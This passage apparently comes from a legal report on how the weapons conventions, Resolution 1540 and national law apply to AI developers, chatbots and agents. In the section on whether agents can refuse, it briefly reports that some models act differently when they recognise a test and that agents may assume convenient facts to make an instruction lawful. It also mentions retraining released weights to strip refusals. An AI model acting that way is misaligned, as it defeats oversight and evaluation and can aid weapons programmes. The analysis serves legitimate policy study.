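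Forbidden assistance under the conventions probably requires knowledge of the weapons purpose, although neither clause says so. Otherwise, a state would be in breach if a chemical plant it owned sold an ordinary solvent to a customer who secretly passed it to a weapons programme. Members have never applied the CWC that way. They allow trade in chemicals with both civil and military uses, and in some cases require a certificate of the buyer's intended use. The other two verbs, "encourage" and "induce", also describe things that people normally do on purpose.

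### A company's chatbot answers a terrorist

Suppose a terrorist asks a commercial chatbot how to purify a nerve agent, the safeguards fail, and the answer works. This case meets most of the CWC clause's requirements. "Anyone" includes the terrorist, "in any way" covers advice, and producing the agent is a banned activity.

However, no state has assisted him. The company is not an organ of its government, answering chemistry questions is not an exercise of governmental authority, and no official told the company to answer this one. Its government may have breached a separate duty to prevent and punish such help, which the next section discusses. If the cell wanted anthrax, the BWC clause might not apply even to a chatbot run by a ministry, because a cell is not a state.

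The result would change if an intelligence service asked the company to switch off the safeguards for a foreign militia. The company would then be acting on the state's instructions, and its help would be attributed to the state under Article 8. A minister might also adopt the company's conduct under Article 11 by publicly endorsing it as the government's own. Expressing regret or deciding not to prosecute would not count as adoption.

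The company could still break national criminal law, but it is usually difficult to show that it knew what the user was planning. In this case no employee has read the exchange. Even if the terrorist described his plans, the description is stored among millions of other conversations, and it would be hard to argue that anyone at the company knew of it. Knowledge would be easier to show if the company's monitoring software flagged the account and an employee read the messages but let the user continue.

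### A state-owned laboratory publishes a model

When a laboratory releases a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers. They can also retrain it so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests, and the laboratory can't take the weights back.

A defence ministry's own laboratory is an organ of the state, so its publication of the work is an act of the state, even if its director exceeded her authority by approving the release. A public university with an independent governing board is probably not a state organ, and a commercial company probably isn't either, even if the government holds its shares. But if a minister ordered either of them to publish, the publication would be an act of the state under Article 8.

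An open release can also assist a recipient on the BWC's short list, because anyone can download the model, including states with secret biological weapons programmes. If one of those states used it to produce a germ, the laboratory that released the model would have helped "any State", a recipient that Article III names.

The case for calling the release a breach draws on the 2025 United Nations document's view of export controls, which is that governments should authorise transfers relevant to the BWC only when the convention does not prohibit the intended use. A laboratory that publishes weights cannot check how people intend to use them. If "transfers relevant to the Convention" includes software, an open release could never meet this standard.

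But the same standard would rule out publishing many textbooks and scientific articles, and the conventions promote scientific exchange. In its final document, the 2011 conference urged states with advanced biotechnology to promote technology transfer "on an equal and non-discriminatory basis", while acknowledging that advances in the field could increase the potential for misuse. A government could fairly present an open model for biology as the kind of sharing other members had asked for.

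Lack of knowledge is the greater obstacle to counting a model's release as forbidden assistance. When a laboratory releases a model, it knows that some people who download it may have bad intentions, but it doesn't know of any particular weapon the model will help make. The release would be much harder to defend if officials knew that a given foreign weapons programme was waiting for the model, or if the laboratory had trained it specifically on production methods for a known warfare agent.

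### An agent takes a step that nobody intended

AI agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, using tools such as email and ordering software. O'Keefe and colleagues warn in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that as agents improve, they will become more capable of actions that would be illegal if humans performed them.

Suppose a government's agricultural institute tells an AI agent to find a manufacturer for a new pesticide. The agent emails full production instructions for a related but far more toxic compound to a company that turns out to be a front for another state's chemical weapons programme. Nobody at the institute read the email or wanted this to happen.

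The institute is an organ of the state, and the simplest view is that the state acted through it, whatever software it used. Maas and Olasunkanmi reach a similar result in *Treaty-Following AI*. They propose an evolutive reading of the ILC's articles, one that adapts to new circumstances, under which the acts of certain AI agents would be attributable to the states that deploy them. They call this a modest legal development and do not claim that it is settled law. Article 7 is a useful comparison because it already makes a state responsible for an official who exceeds his orders.

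Another possibility is to give agents their own legal duties and hold them accountable, without granting them the full rights of legal persons. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, calls this the central innovation in the proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues. Maas and Olasunkanmi do not adopt this approach for treaties, and consider full legal personhood for agents superfluous and possibly counterproductive. Such duties would make little difference under the CWC, because its assistance clause binds member states, and "anyone" in that clause refers to those they may not help. An agent with duties under national law would still have none under the convention.

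It remains unclear whether the state knew. The agent may have collected shipping records that together showed the company was a front. If only human officials' knowledge counts, a government could avoid responsibility by letting machines deal with suspicious customers. But if everything in an agent's files counts, the government would be held to know vast amounts that no official has ever seen. A sensible middle position might be to ask what warnings the agent was set up to pass on and whether anybody ignored them, though neither the conventions nor the ILC's articles address the point.

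#### Could the agent refuse?

Maas and Olasunkanmi would prefer to prevent the email from being sent. They propose that states deploy agents that follow instructions except where doing so would breach a designated treaty. If the technical problems can be solved, states could then make promises about their agents' behaviour that other states could verify.

There is some evidence that AI systems can handle the legal part. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite an experiment in which researchers anonymously submitted AI-written pleadings to the 2025 Jessup competition, a prestigious international law contest for students. Judges gave the pleadings average to superior scores, some nearly perfect, but found the substantive analysis weaker than the organisation and clarity.

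Other results are less encouraging. Legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could correctly describe how lawyers identify customary international law but did not follow that method. The models searched the general literature and relied on sources such as reports by non-profit groups, instead of looking for evidence of what states do and consider themselves bound to do. Maas and Olasunkanmi also warn that an agent trained to please its users might assume unlikely facts because they would make an instruction lawful. Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, so an agent could pass a test of treaty compliance and still break the treaty in use.

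The habit of assuming convenient facts would be especially troublesome under the two conventions, because the general purpose criterion makes legality depend on what a chemical or germ is for. The main rules are short enough for any current model to read before each action, but an agent that understood the CWC perfectly could still send the email because it believed the customer's story about pesticides.

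The proposal is also narrower than its title suggests. Maas and Olasunkanmi concentrate on new treaties written for AI agents and leave existing treaties for later work. They also do not cover agents that private companies deploy, though much of the concern about AI and weapons is about those agents. Research on the subject is still at an early stage. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises the ideas participants discussed without presenting them as a consensus.

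### Do published evaluations prove knowledge?

Developers of advanced models test them for dangerous abilities and often publish the results in a system card. Anthropic said in its June 2026 *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

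After such a statement, neither the company nor a government that had read the card could plausibly claim surprise that the model could help a weapon maker. The phrase "well-resourced" is also legally relevant, because state weapons programmes are among the best-resourced threat actors, and states are the recipients that the BWC's assistance clause does cover. A state laboratory that published a model after reaching the same finding in its own tests could not then argue that it had thought the model harmless.

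The counterargument is that foreseeing misuse in general is not the same as knowing about a particular crime. Anthropic's finding concerns what a model can do, but responsibility under Article 16 depends on what the helper knew about the wrongful act. According to the ILC's commentary, a state that gives aid does not normally assume the risk that the recipient will use it unlawfully. The finding also concerns the model without safeguards, so it doesn't show that Anthropic expects users of the protected version to get the same help.

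In the 1980s the Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat sold Saddam Hussein's government over a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas. A court in The Hague convicted him in 2005 of complicity in war crimes because he knew who his customer was and what the chemical was for. It acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors had not proved that he knew of the intent to destroy the Kurds. The case concerned individual criminal guilt, which has its own rules, but it shows that a court may require proof of knowledge specific to each crime. An AI company with millions of anonymous users rarely knows as much about a user and their purpose as van Anraat knew about his customer.

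The reply is persuasive for the system card taken alone, but less so when the laboratory has also received a specific warning. An intelligence agency might tell a state laboratory that a named weapons programme is using its model through a paid account. If the laboratory has already found that the model provides significant uplift, and keeps the account open, it knows both who is receiving the help and how useful it is. Under Moynihan's approach, it could not avoid responsibility by refusing to look into the warning. The evaluation would then be important evidence that the help was not trivial.

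Lawyers should also be cautious about treating evaluations as proof of guilt, because a developer that feared this would have an incentive to test less or keep its results secret. Governments would then learn less about which models are dangerous. Published findings are better suited to deciding what precautions a government should have required, since a duty to prevent harm can arise before anybody knows who will cause it.

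## What must governments do about private AI developers?

A government can breach the conventions by doing too little to stop other people from making biological or chemical weapons, even if it has never helped them. This duty to prevent is probably the strongest basis in existing law for constraining AI companies, because it concerns private conduct and can apply even when a government doesn't know of any particular plot. But the duty falls on governments, so a company's obligations depend on the laws its government passes.

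### The duty in the treaties and in Resolution 1540

Article IV of the BWC requires members to take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the acts listed in Article I. Governments prohibit these acts by passing laws, but preventing them may also take inspections, licences and police work. Article IV doesn't expressly cover transfers or assistance, but a Review Conference has asked members to prohibit and prevent acts that would breach any provision of the convention.

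Article VII of the CWC, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces, more specifically requires states to back their ban on private weapon making with penal legislation. A state must also "not permit" prohibited activities in any place under its control. According to OPCW guidance, "penal" can mean criminal or administrative sanctions, so a government could punish some violations with a regulator's fine. An OPCW checklist for legislators includes a ban on helping anyone engage in a prohibited activity.

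The first paragraph of Resolution 1540 bans government support for non-state actors who seek these weapons. The second requires governments to adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" against private weapon making. These laws must also cover anyone who tries to "participate in them as an accomplice, assist or finance them", as quoted in the Nautilus Institute's *The UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. For biological weapons, this fills the gap that the BWC leaves on private assistance.

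Paragraph 3 of *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) requires states to have domestic controls to prevent the spread of biological and chemical weapons, including controls over "related materials". The resolution defines these materials to include technology that "could be used for the design, development, production or use" of the weapons. The word "design" could help supporters of AI red lines make their case, since many of them worry that a model could help someone design a pathogen or a nerve agent.

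However, the definition also requires that a treaty, a multilateral arrangement or a national control list already cover the technology. Neither convention mentions AI models, so a model counts as related material only if an arrangement or a list covers it. The duty to control AI under this paragraph therefore depends largely on what governments have already chosen to control. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the American export control list. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule.

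Existing export control lists cover some of what a model might produce. The Australia Group, a club of exporting states, decided in 2002 to control intangible transfers of knowledge (Enemark, 2017, *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*). EU law defines controlled technology as specific information necessary for developing, producing or using listed goods. Detailed instructions for producing a listed virus might meet that definition even if a chatbot wrote them. The weights of a general model would be hard to describe as specific information about any virus, though a model trained on production records for listed agents would be a closer case.

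### What does due diligence require?

International lawyers usually treat a duty to prevent harm as a duty of due diligence. A state must make reasonable efforts but does not have to succeed, so a terrorist attack does not by itself prove that the host government broke the law.

In the Srebrenica case, the International Court of Justice held that the duty to prevent genocide arises when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. This is a much lower standard of knowledge than the Court applied to complicity. Under the same standard, a government could not excuse itself by saying it never knew who would misuse a model. If a developer in its capital had published a finding that the model could significantly help weapon makers, officials should normally have learned of the risk.

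How much a state must do depends partly on its influence over the people who might cause the harm. A state that hosts a developer can inspect its offices, demand documents and pass laws that bind it. A state whose citizens only use the developer's chatbot can do less, although it can still police those citizens.

In a 2010 environmental dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice held that due diligence requires governments to adopt suitable rules and be vigilant in enforcing them against public and private operators. A year later, judges of the Law of the Sea Tribunal advised that the standard is stricter for riskier activities and can rise as scientific knowledge grows. A standard that can rise would suit AI, since a measure that was adequate for the models of 2023 may be inadequate now.

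The most helpful recent authority for supporters of red lines is the International Court of Justice's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The Court advised that a state may be responsible if it fails to take the regulatory measures needed to limit emissions by private companies under its jurisdiction. A state can therefore breach international law by failing to regulate companies, even if their conduct is not attributable to it. The opinion was about climate obligations, however, and no international court appears to have ruled on what Article IV of the BWC requires.

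### Can failure to regulate a model breach the duty?

Suppose a government knows that a company is about to release a model that gives novices substantial help with a dangerous pathogen. The company has few safeguards, and no law requires it to add more.

The argument that a government would breach the BWC by not requiring safeguards from an AI developer starts from the words "any necessary measures" and "prevent". Criminal law deters some people, but a person willing to start a pandemic may not fear prison, and punishment afterwards would not help the victims. The developer is easier to regulate than potential attackers because it is one company at a known address, and they could be anywhere. UNODA's *National Implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention* says that members must turn their commitments into "effective national action". If requiring safeguards is the only effective way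 left to stop private weapon making, it seems to be a necessary measure.

The main objection is that the treaties leave the choice of means to each state. Members act "in accordance with" their own constitutional processes, and UNODA accepts that the necessary measures depend on each state's circumstances and legal system. Resolution 1540 gives similar freedom. The WTO notes that the resolution doesn't prescribe specific trade measures, although several states have introduced them because of it. A government could say it prefers to control the places where a design becomes a weapon, for example by licensing laboratories that hold dangerous germs, making DNA suppliers screen their orders and funding police who investigate terrorism.

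This objection is strong where those other controls exist and work. It is much weaker where a government has no DNA screening, lax laboratory rules and no plan for AI, because a state may choose its means but must include some that could work.

Timing is a further difficulty, because under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state generally breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event happens. The International Court of Justice took the same view of the duty to prevent genocide. Someone who complained before any attack would therefore have to rely on the separate obligation in Article IV to take measures, and show that the state had failed to take a necessary one. That is possible in principle, but no member of the BWC appears to have accused another of breaching Article IV by leaving an AI model unregulated. The way members apply a treaty helps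 to show what it means, so their silence counts against the broader reading for now.

A government therefore probably does not breach its obligations just by leaving one capable model unregulated, but it probably would by doing nothing at all about a serious and well-documented risk.

### National weapons offences

Criminal liability usually depends on what the accused knew or intended, and the American and British offences show how far that test can apply to AI companies.

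Section 175 of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to knowingly develop, produce, transfer or possess a biological agent, toxin or delivery system "for use as a weapon", or to knowingly assist "a foreign state or any organization" in doing so. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. It is a lesser offence to knowingly possess an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. The clause on assistance does not mention individuals, but the general federal law on accomplices covers people who intentionally help a lone attacker.

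Section 229 is the equivalent provision for chemical weapons and follows the CWC closely. Nobody may knowingly develop, make, hold or use one, or knowingly "assist or induce, in any way, any person" to do so. The Supreme Court narrowed the section in 2014 in *Bond v. United States*. Carol Anne Bond had spread irritant chemicals on the car, mailbox and door of a woman who was having an affair with Bond's husband. The Court held that Congress had not clearly meant the section, which implements an arms treaty, to cover such a local assault. A court might be similarly reluctant to extend the section to an ordinary software business.

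Section 842(p) forbids people to teach others how to make or use a weapon of mass destruction, or to distribute information on the subject, if they intend someone to use the information for a federal crime of violence or know that a particular recipient intends to do so. An extremist who set up a chatbot to coach his followers in making ricin could be guilty. A company that distributes a general model normally has neither that intent nor that knowledge, even if it knows that some customer may be dangerous.

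In Britain, the Biological Weapons Act 1974 closely repeats Article I of the BWC and applies it to every person. For development and production, the Act does not state what the accused must have known, but British courts normally presume that a serious crime requires a guilty mind. In 2001 Parliament added an offence that covers the transfer of an agent or toxin by anyone who "knows or has reason to believe" that someone is likely to use it for a non-peaceful purpose. "Reason to believe" would cover a careless supplier, but the offence does not extend to advice about agents or toxins.

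Under the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, an object is not a chemical weapon if the person who develops, makes or holds it intends only permitted uses. Someone accused of possessing or transferring a chemical weapon also has a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had reason to suspect what it was. Neither this Act nor the Biological Weapons Act 1974 has a broad offence of assistance worded like the CWC's, so prosecutors would rely mainly on the general law of complicity, which requires intention or knowledge, or on the Serious Crime Act 2007. Under the 2007 Act, it can be enough that a person believes a crime will be committed and that their act will assist it.

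The Terrorism Act 2000 comes closer to covering AI, because it makes it an offence to provide instruction in making or using chemical or biological weapons, including by making the instruction generally available. The accused has a defence if their purpose was wholly unconnected with terrorism, which a commercial developer should find easy to prove.

| Offence | What the accused must know or intend | Who could be caught |
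|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 175 | Knowledge and, for the main offence, a weapons purpose | A user who starts work on a weapon; a developer or deployer that knowingly helps a state or organisation do so |
| 18 U.S.C. 229 | Knowledge | A user who starts work on a weapon; a developer or deployer that knowingly helps anyone do so |
| 18 U.S.C. 842(p) | Intent that the information serve a violent crime, or knowledge of a recipient's plan | A user who passes instructions on; a developer or deployer with that intent or knowledge |
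| Biological Weapons Act 1974 | Not stated for development; knowledge or reason to believe for transfers | A user who develops a weapon or passes on an agent; a developer or deployer mainly as an accomplice |
| Chemical Weapons Act 1996 | Intended purpose, with a defence of ignorance for possession and transfer | A user who develops or holds a weapon; a developer or deployer mainly as an accomplice |

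The user who wants a weapon is the easiest to convict under these laws, though asking a chatbot a question will often not be enough. A business that runs a chatbot for the public faces a greater risk of criminal liability than a company that only trained the model, because it can see conversations and may learn of a plan. An honest but careless developer will usually have committed none of these crimes. American and British law therefore does much more to prohibit making weapons than to prevent companies from carelessly making weapons easier to build.

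### The Dutch licence for bird flu research

Governments can use export controls to restrict dangerous knowledge even when they don't suspect its owner of meaning harm. The Netherlands tested this in a dispute with Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam.

In September 2011 Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team had changed the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, whose respiratory systems resemble those of humans. The team submitted a step-by-step account to the American journal *Science*. A US advisory board on biosecurity first recommended that journals omit the methods. In March 2012, after experts at the World Health Organization had urged full publication, the board reversed its position and backed a revised version of Fouchier's paper by twelve votes to six.

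The Dutch government meanwhile acted separately under export law. In a March letter to the lower house of parliament, ministers wrote that sending detailed information about the virus outside the EU required an export licence. The EU's control list covered both the virus and technology for developing or producing it. Fouchier said that his team would "simply never apply for an export permit on a scientific manuscript", according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. Enemark reports that an intentional or severely negligent violation carried up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. Fouchier applied under protest on 24 April, and the government granted the licence three days later. *Science* published the paper that June.

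The medical centre then challenged the government's right to demand a licence. EU rules exempted "basic scientific research" and information already in the public domain. Fouchier claimed both exemptions, arguing that he had wanted to understand how flu spreads among mammals and that other scientists had already published his methods.

The district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments in September 2013. It held that making the virus airborne was a practical goal, so the work was not basic research, and that the team's choices had produced new results even if the methods were old. The judges read the exemptions narrowly because the rules were meant above all to stop weapons from spreading. In Enemark's account, they reasoned that letting researchers decide what counts as basic research would compromise the state's obligations under Resolution 1540. Charatsis notes in *Setting the Publication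 of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process* that the court accepted that licensing could delay science but gave priority to monitoring sensitive work.

In 2015 the Amsterdam appeal court annulled this judgment without deciding whether the government had been right. Fouchier had received his licence without conditions and had suffered no damage that a ruling could remedy. The judges therefore concluded that the government should not have considered his objection and that the district court should not have heard the case.

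No surviving judgment determines whether the research was basic or applied, or whether the state could demand a licence at all. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher interviewed in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), pointed out that publishing a paper in a Dutch journal would formally need no licence, although readers abroad might see it within minutes. He thought it slightly ridiculous to expect scientists to get a licence before speaking at a conference. Charatsis adds that it isn't clear whether the author or the journal is the exporter, or who the end user is when anyone can read the paper.

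Ministers nevertheless treated the system as intact. In October 2015 they told parliament that researchers still had to check before publishing whether they needed a licence (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2015).

The case shows that a government can link Resolution 1540 to a control on knowledge, and one court found the link convincing. The case is weak authority for AI, because the appeal court annulled the judgment and the dispute concerned a listed virus. If a government listed a class of model weights, the Haarlem court's reasoning would support requiring a licence before their release. The public-domain exemption might not help the developer, because the weights would still be private when it applied for the licence.

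Licensing the release of models could be more manageable than licensing research papers. A European society of virologists estimated that Dutch scientists alone published about 100 manuscripts a year on listed pathogens, while a country might have only a few advanced models to review. Licensing each chatbot answer, however, would be impossible. Enemark mainly objected that officials could only block the paper or allow full publication, and he proposed that they also be able to let the authors share it with selected recipients. A licence for an AI model could likewise give vetted laboratories access without permitting an open release.

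The Dutch government also discovered that its other rules were incomplete. In a September 2012 letter in the Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), ministers reported that they had no complete list of sites holding dangerous pathogens, very few legal requirements for security against deliberate misuse, and no policy for handling risky research from proposal to publication. The Netherlands had belonged to the BWC for three decades by then. Other governments may well have similar gaps, and a government that finds them only after a controversy has not been very diligent in preventing weapons.

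### Do the AI statutes carry out the conventions?

Some national laws explicitly implement the weapons treaties. Congress declared that one purpose of section 175 was to implement the BWC. Section 229 comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. The EU export regulation at issue in Fouchier's case referred to Resolution 1540 in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose.

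The main AI statutes are not presented as implementing the conventions. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. One such risk is that a model gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and so contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The law doesn't cite either convention, and it defines the risk by the help given and the scale of harm.

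New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also covers these weapons without relying on the treaties. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which was closer to a red line than anything in California's SB 53. The amended Act instead follows SB 53 in requiring companies to publish safety frameworks and report incidents.

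The EU's AI Act rests on the EU's powers over the internal market and data protection. It requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A recital mentions the danger that models could lower barriers to developing chemical and biological weapons, but it doesn't cite the BWC or the CWC. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would do little to restrain a government's own weapons programme.

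A law can help a state meet a treaty duty without mentioning the treaty. The United States could cite SB 53 as one of its measures under Article IV of the BWC, and EU governments could cite the AI Act. If they did so regularly, they would strengthen the argument that the duty to prevent extends to AI developers. But legislators did not need that argument to pass these laws. They could also repeal them without breaching either convention, provided their other measures were adequate.

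### A state that hosts a developer

Suppose a country belongs to both conventions and hosts one company that trains advanced AI models. The company has just reported that its latest model, without safeguards, could significantly help a weapons programme. Under existing law, the government has these duties:

- It must prohibit everyone on its territory, including the company, from developing, making, acquiring or keeping biological and chemical weapons, and back this with penalties (BWC Article IV, CWC Article VII and Resolution 1540).
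- It must outlaw private help with these weapons. For chemical weapons this follows from the CWC as well as from Resolution 1540, and for biological weapons mainly from the resolution.
- It must apply its criminal law on chemical weapons to its own nationals abroad, such as an engineer who advises a foreign poison-gas programme.
- It must enforce these laws. If the company reports that a user seems to be making a nerve agent, the police cannot simply file the report away.
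- Its own agencies must not support non-state actors who seek the weapons, for example by giving a militia access to the model for that purpose.
- It must maintain effective export controls on related materials. The company would need a licence to send listed technology abroad if national law required one, but its model is not automatically on the list.
- It must make reasonable efforts to prevent private weapon making, taking account of what the company has reported. This is the least settled of the duties where AI is concerned.

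The government could meet the last duty by requiring the company to test its safeguards, or by restricting access to the unprotected model. It could also leave the company alone and tighten its controls on laboratories and DNA suppliers. If those controls worked, another member would struggle to show that the government had breached either convention.

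## Can the conventions be extended to AI without a new treaty?

Governments have a duty to make reasonable efforts to stop private actors from making biological or chemical weapons. This duty would be much clearer if the members of the two conventions agreed on what it requires for AI. They could do this without a new treaty, but the easier ways of reaching an agreement would achieve less.

| Route | Agreement needed | What it could do about AI |
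|---|---|---|
| Agreed reading at a Review Conference | Consensus, in practice | Clarify duties that governments already have |
| Decision of the CWC's annual conference | Consensus if possible, otherwise two-thirds of those voting for or against | Clarify the CWC, or give the OPCW new tasks |
| Change to the CWC's chemical schedules | Usually a recommendation by the Executive Council that no member opposes; otherwise a decision of the conference | List chemicals that AI helped to find |
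| Amendment of the BWC | Acceptance by a majority of members | Create new duties, but only for members that accept them |
| Amendment of the CWC | A majority of all members with no vote against, then ratification by every state that voted in favour | Create new duties for all members |

### Why an agreed reading counts

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains the standard rules for interpreting treaties. Under Article 31, an interpreter starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Under Article 31(3), the interpreter must also take into account any later agreement between the parties on what the treaty means or how to apply it, later practice that establishes such an agreement, and other relevant rules of international law that apply between the parties. The Vienna Convention came into force in 1980 and does not formally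 apply to older treaties such as the BWC, but international courts treat Article 31 as customary law.

In 2018 the International Law Commission adopted conclusions on these later agreements. It accepted that a treaty conference's decision, whatever its form, can be an agreement on interpretation if the parties agree in substance on what the treaty means. It also warned that consensus doesn't prove agreement in substance, because a government may let a text pass without agreeing with it.

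The Commission used the BWC as an example in its commentary. It cited the treaty's Implementation Support Unit, which counts a text as an "additional agreement" of a Review Conference if it interprets or elaborates a provision, or if it gives instructions, guidelines or recommendations for carrying one out. A single declaration can do both, so a lawyer who relies on a sentence about AI would have to show that members meant it as an interpretation of the treaty and not just a recommendation.

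The Commission also presumed that parties who agree on a reading intend to interpret their treaty, not to amend it. It found no general acceptance that states can amend a treaty through their later practice. An agreed reading can therefore clarify words already in the text, but it is a poor way to create a duty that the words do not support.

### What could a Review Conference say about AI?

BWC members have made declarations about new science since their first Review Conference in 1980. In 1986 they reaffirmed that Article I applied to developments in microbiology, genetic engineering and biotechnology. By 2006 they had extended this to all developments in the life sciences and in "other fields of science relevant to the Convention". Computer science can easily be such a field, so this wording arguably covers AI already.

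When members of the Biological Weapons Convention declared that Article I applied to genetic engineering, they meant that it banned any germ altered in this way that had no peaceful justification. They did not ban the technique or the machines that carry it out, which laboratories everywhere use. Applied to AI in the same way, Article I covers a germ designed with an AI model, but not the model.

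A Review Conference could easily repeat the point and name AI. This would be a useful signal, but it would add nothing to the law.

It would be more useful for members to declare that the "necessary measures" Article IV requires include reasonable safeguards on AI models that could help people make biological weapons. Review Conferences have set a good precedent by calling on members to protect dangerous germs in laboratories and in transit as part of carrying out Article IV, although the article does not mention laboratory security. A similar statement on AI would still be interpretation, because which measures are necessary has always depended on the danger. It would also answer the objection that no member has ever treated Article IV as requiring rules for AI developers.

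A declaration that nobody may train a model above a capability threshold, whatever its purpose, would be hard to present as interpretation because it would disregard the purpose test in Article I.

The CWC has Review Conferences too, and the next is due in 2028. The 2018 and 2023 conferences both ended without a final document that all members accepted, so there is only modest hope that members will agree on how the convention applies to AI.

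### A decision by vote

The CWC's annual conference may decide on any matter related to the treaty, and its delegates vote, which BWC members don't do in practice. In 2021, they used this power to settle an old argument about drugs that act on the central nervous system.

The argument dated from October 2002, when Chechen militants took hundreds of people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped an aerosol of fentanyl-type drugs into the building, and more than 120 hostages died, nearly all from its effects. The CWC permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement, including riot control, but does not list which chemicals the police may use. Many governments feared that states could use this exception to develop new kinds of chemical weapons.

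In December 2021 the conference adopted an understanding that the aerosolised use of such drugs is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. The vote was 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, and Russia voted against it. The OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Sixth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021) lists 152 participating states, which suggests that 24 did not vote. Abstentions do not count towards the two-thirds majority, so the supporters won easily.

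But 85 states are fewer than half of the CWC's members, which weakens the case for treating the decision as an agreement between the parties. When Australia challenged Japan's Antarctic whaling at the International Court of Justice, it relied partly on resolutions of the International Whaling Commission. In its 2014 judgment, the Court declined to treat resolutions adopted without Japan's support as an agreement on what the whaling convention meant. Russia could make the same argument against the 2021 understanding. The understanding still guides the OPCW's staff and commits its supporters politically, but it is weaker evidence of the CWC's meaning than a text that nobody opposed.

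Supporters of AI red lines could seek a similar vote, for example on a statement that Article VII requires members to stop companies from knowingly offering AI help with chemical weapons. They would probably face the same difficulty, and some resentment of voting in general. At the November 2025 conference, the head of China's delegation, Wang Daxue, complained of "a growing tendency toward politicization and division" that was challenging the OPCW's tradition of consensus (CGTN, 2025). He was not speaking about AI, but China hosts some of the world's leading AI developers, and an interpretation adopted over its objection would have little effect on them.

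### Changing the chemical schedules

The CWC has a simplified procedure for technical changes to its annexes, and every change to the chemical schedules must go through it. A member sends a proposal to the OPCW's director-general, who evaluates it, and the Executive Council then recommends whether to adopt it. If the Council recommends adoption and no member objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If a member objects, the annual conference decides.

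Members first added chemicals to the schedules in 2019, the year after the Novichok attack in England. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands made one proposal, and Russia, which denied any part in the attack, made another. The conference adopted revised versions of both by consensus that November, adding four entries to Schedule 1. The change took effect in June 2020.

Novichok agents were already chemical weapons before 2019 if someone kept them to poison people. Adding them to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules brought them under the strictest rules on declaration, inspection and transfer. Members could also add a new poison that an AI system had designed, but not the AI system itself, because the schedules list chemicals and the criteria for adding to them concern properties such as toxicity.

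The schedules also change slowly. More than two years passed between the Novichok attack and the new rules, whereas the 2021 drug-discovery experiment produced its list of candidate molecules in hours. According to the OPCW's March 2026 report on AI, thousands of possible relatives of known warfare agents may be similarly lethal but fall outside present controls. Entries that cover whole chemical families, like those of 2019, help, but nobody can list every molecule a program might propose.

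A change to the CWC's annex on verification might be more relevant to AI than a longer list. The report describes cloud laboratories, where robots do chemistry on instructions that customers send over the internet. A RAND Corporation study identified fifteen organisations that offer such services. The scientists warn that monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment may give "only a partial picture" of what these customers are doing. Members could consider requiring declarations from cloud laboratories that handle certain toxic chemicals. Some would surely object that this is a new obligation on industry, not a technical change, and the conference would have to decide.

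### Amendments and the failed protocol

Only a formal amendment or an additional treaty could safely add a ban on models defined by their capability. An amendment to the CWC fails if a single member votes against it. An amendment to the BWC takes effect once a majority of members accept it, but it binds only those that accept it, so a country that hosted a leading AI company could decline. Members have never amended the BWC or the main text of the CWC. When Iran proposed in 1996 to add "use" to Article I of the BWC, members instead reaffirmed that the treaty already banned the use of biological weapons.

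A protocol on AI would in effect be a new treaty, because a protocol is a separate agreement attached to an existing treaty and binds only the states that ratify it. BWC members spent six years negotiating a protocol on verification, which would have included declarations of relevant facilities and visits to them. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the chairman's compromise text of about 200 pages in July 2001, arguing that the measures would not catch violators and would expose the secrets of American biodefence laboratories and drug companies.

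Governments still disagree about whether to try again. In September 2022 Russia proposed new negotiations on a binding protocol with lists of microorganisms, toxins and equipment, according to NEWS.ru's *Стали известны меры России по укреплению конвенции о запрете биооружия*. Longterm Wiki's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary of an analysis of the later talks, describes a choice between a traditional binding system with mandatory inspections and a flexible one that states could opt into. AI would be difficult to add to either, because members couldn't agree in 2001 on visits to physical laboratories and are unlikely to find software inspections easier.

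### Where AI stands under the CWC

The OPCW has studied AI more thoroughly than any BWC body. In October 2024, it and Morocco held a conference on AI in Rabat, with participants from 46 member states. A working group of its Scientific Advisory Board then studied the subject throughout 2025. The group had 15 members from 14 countries, heard 26 presentations, and met in The Hague and Shanghai.

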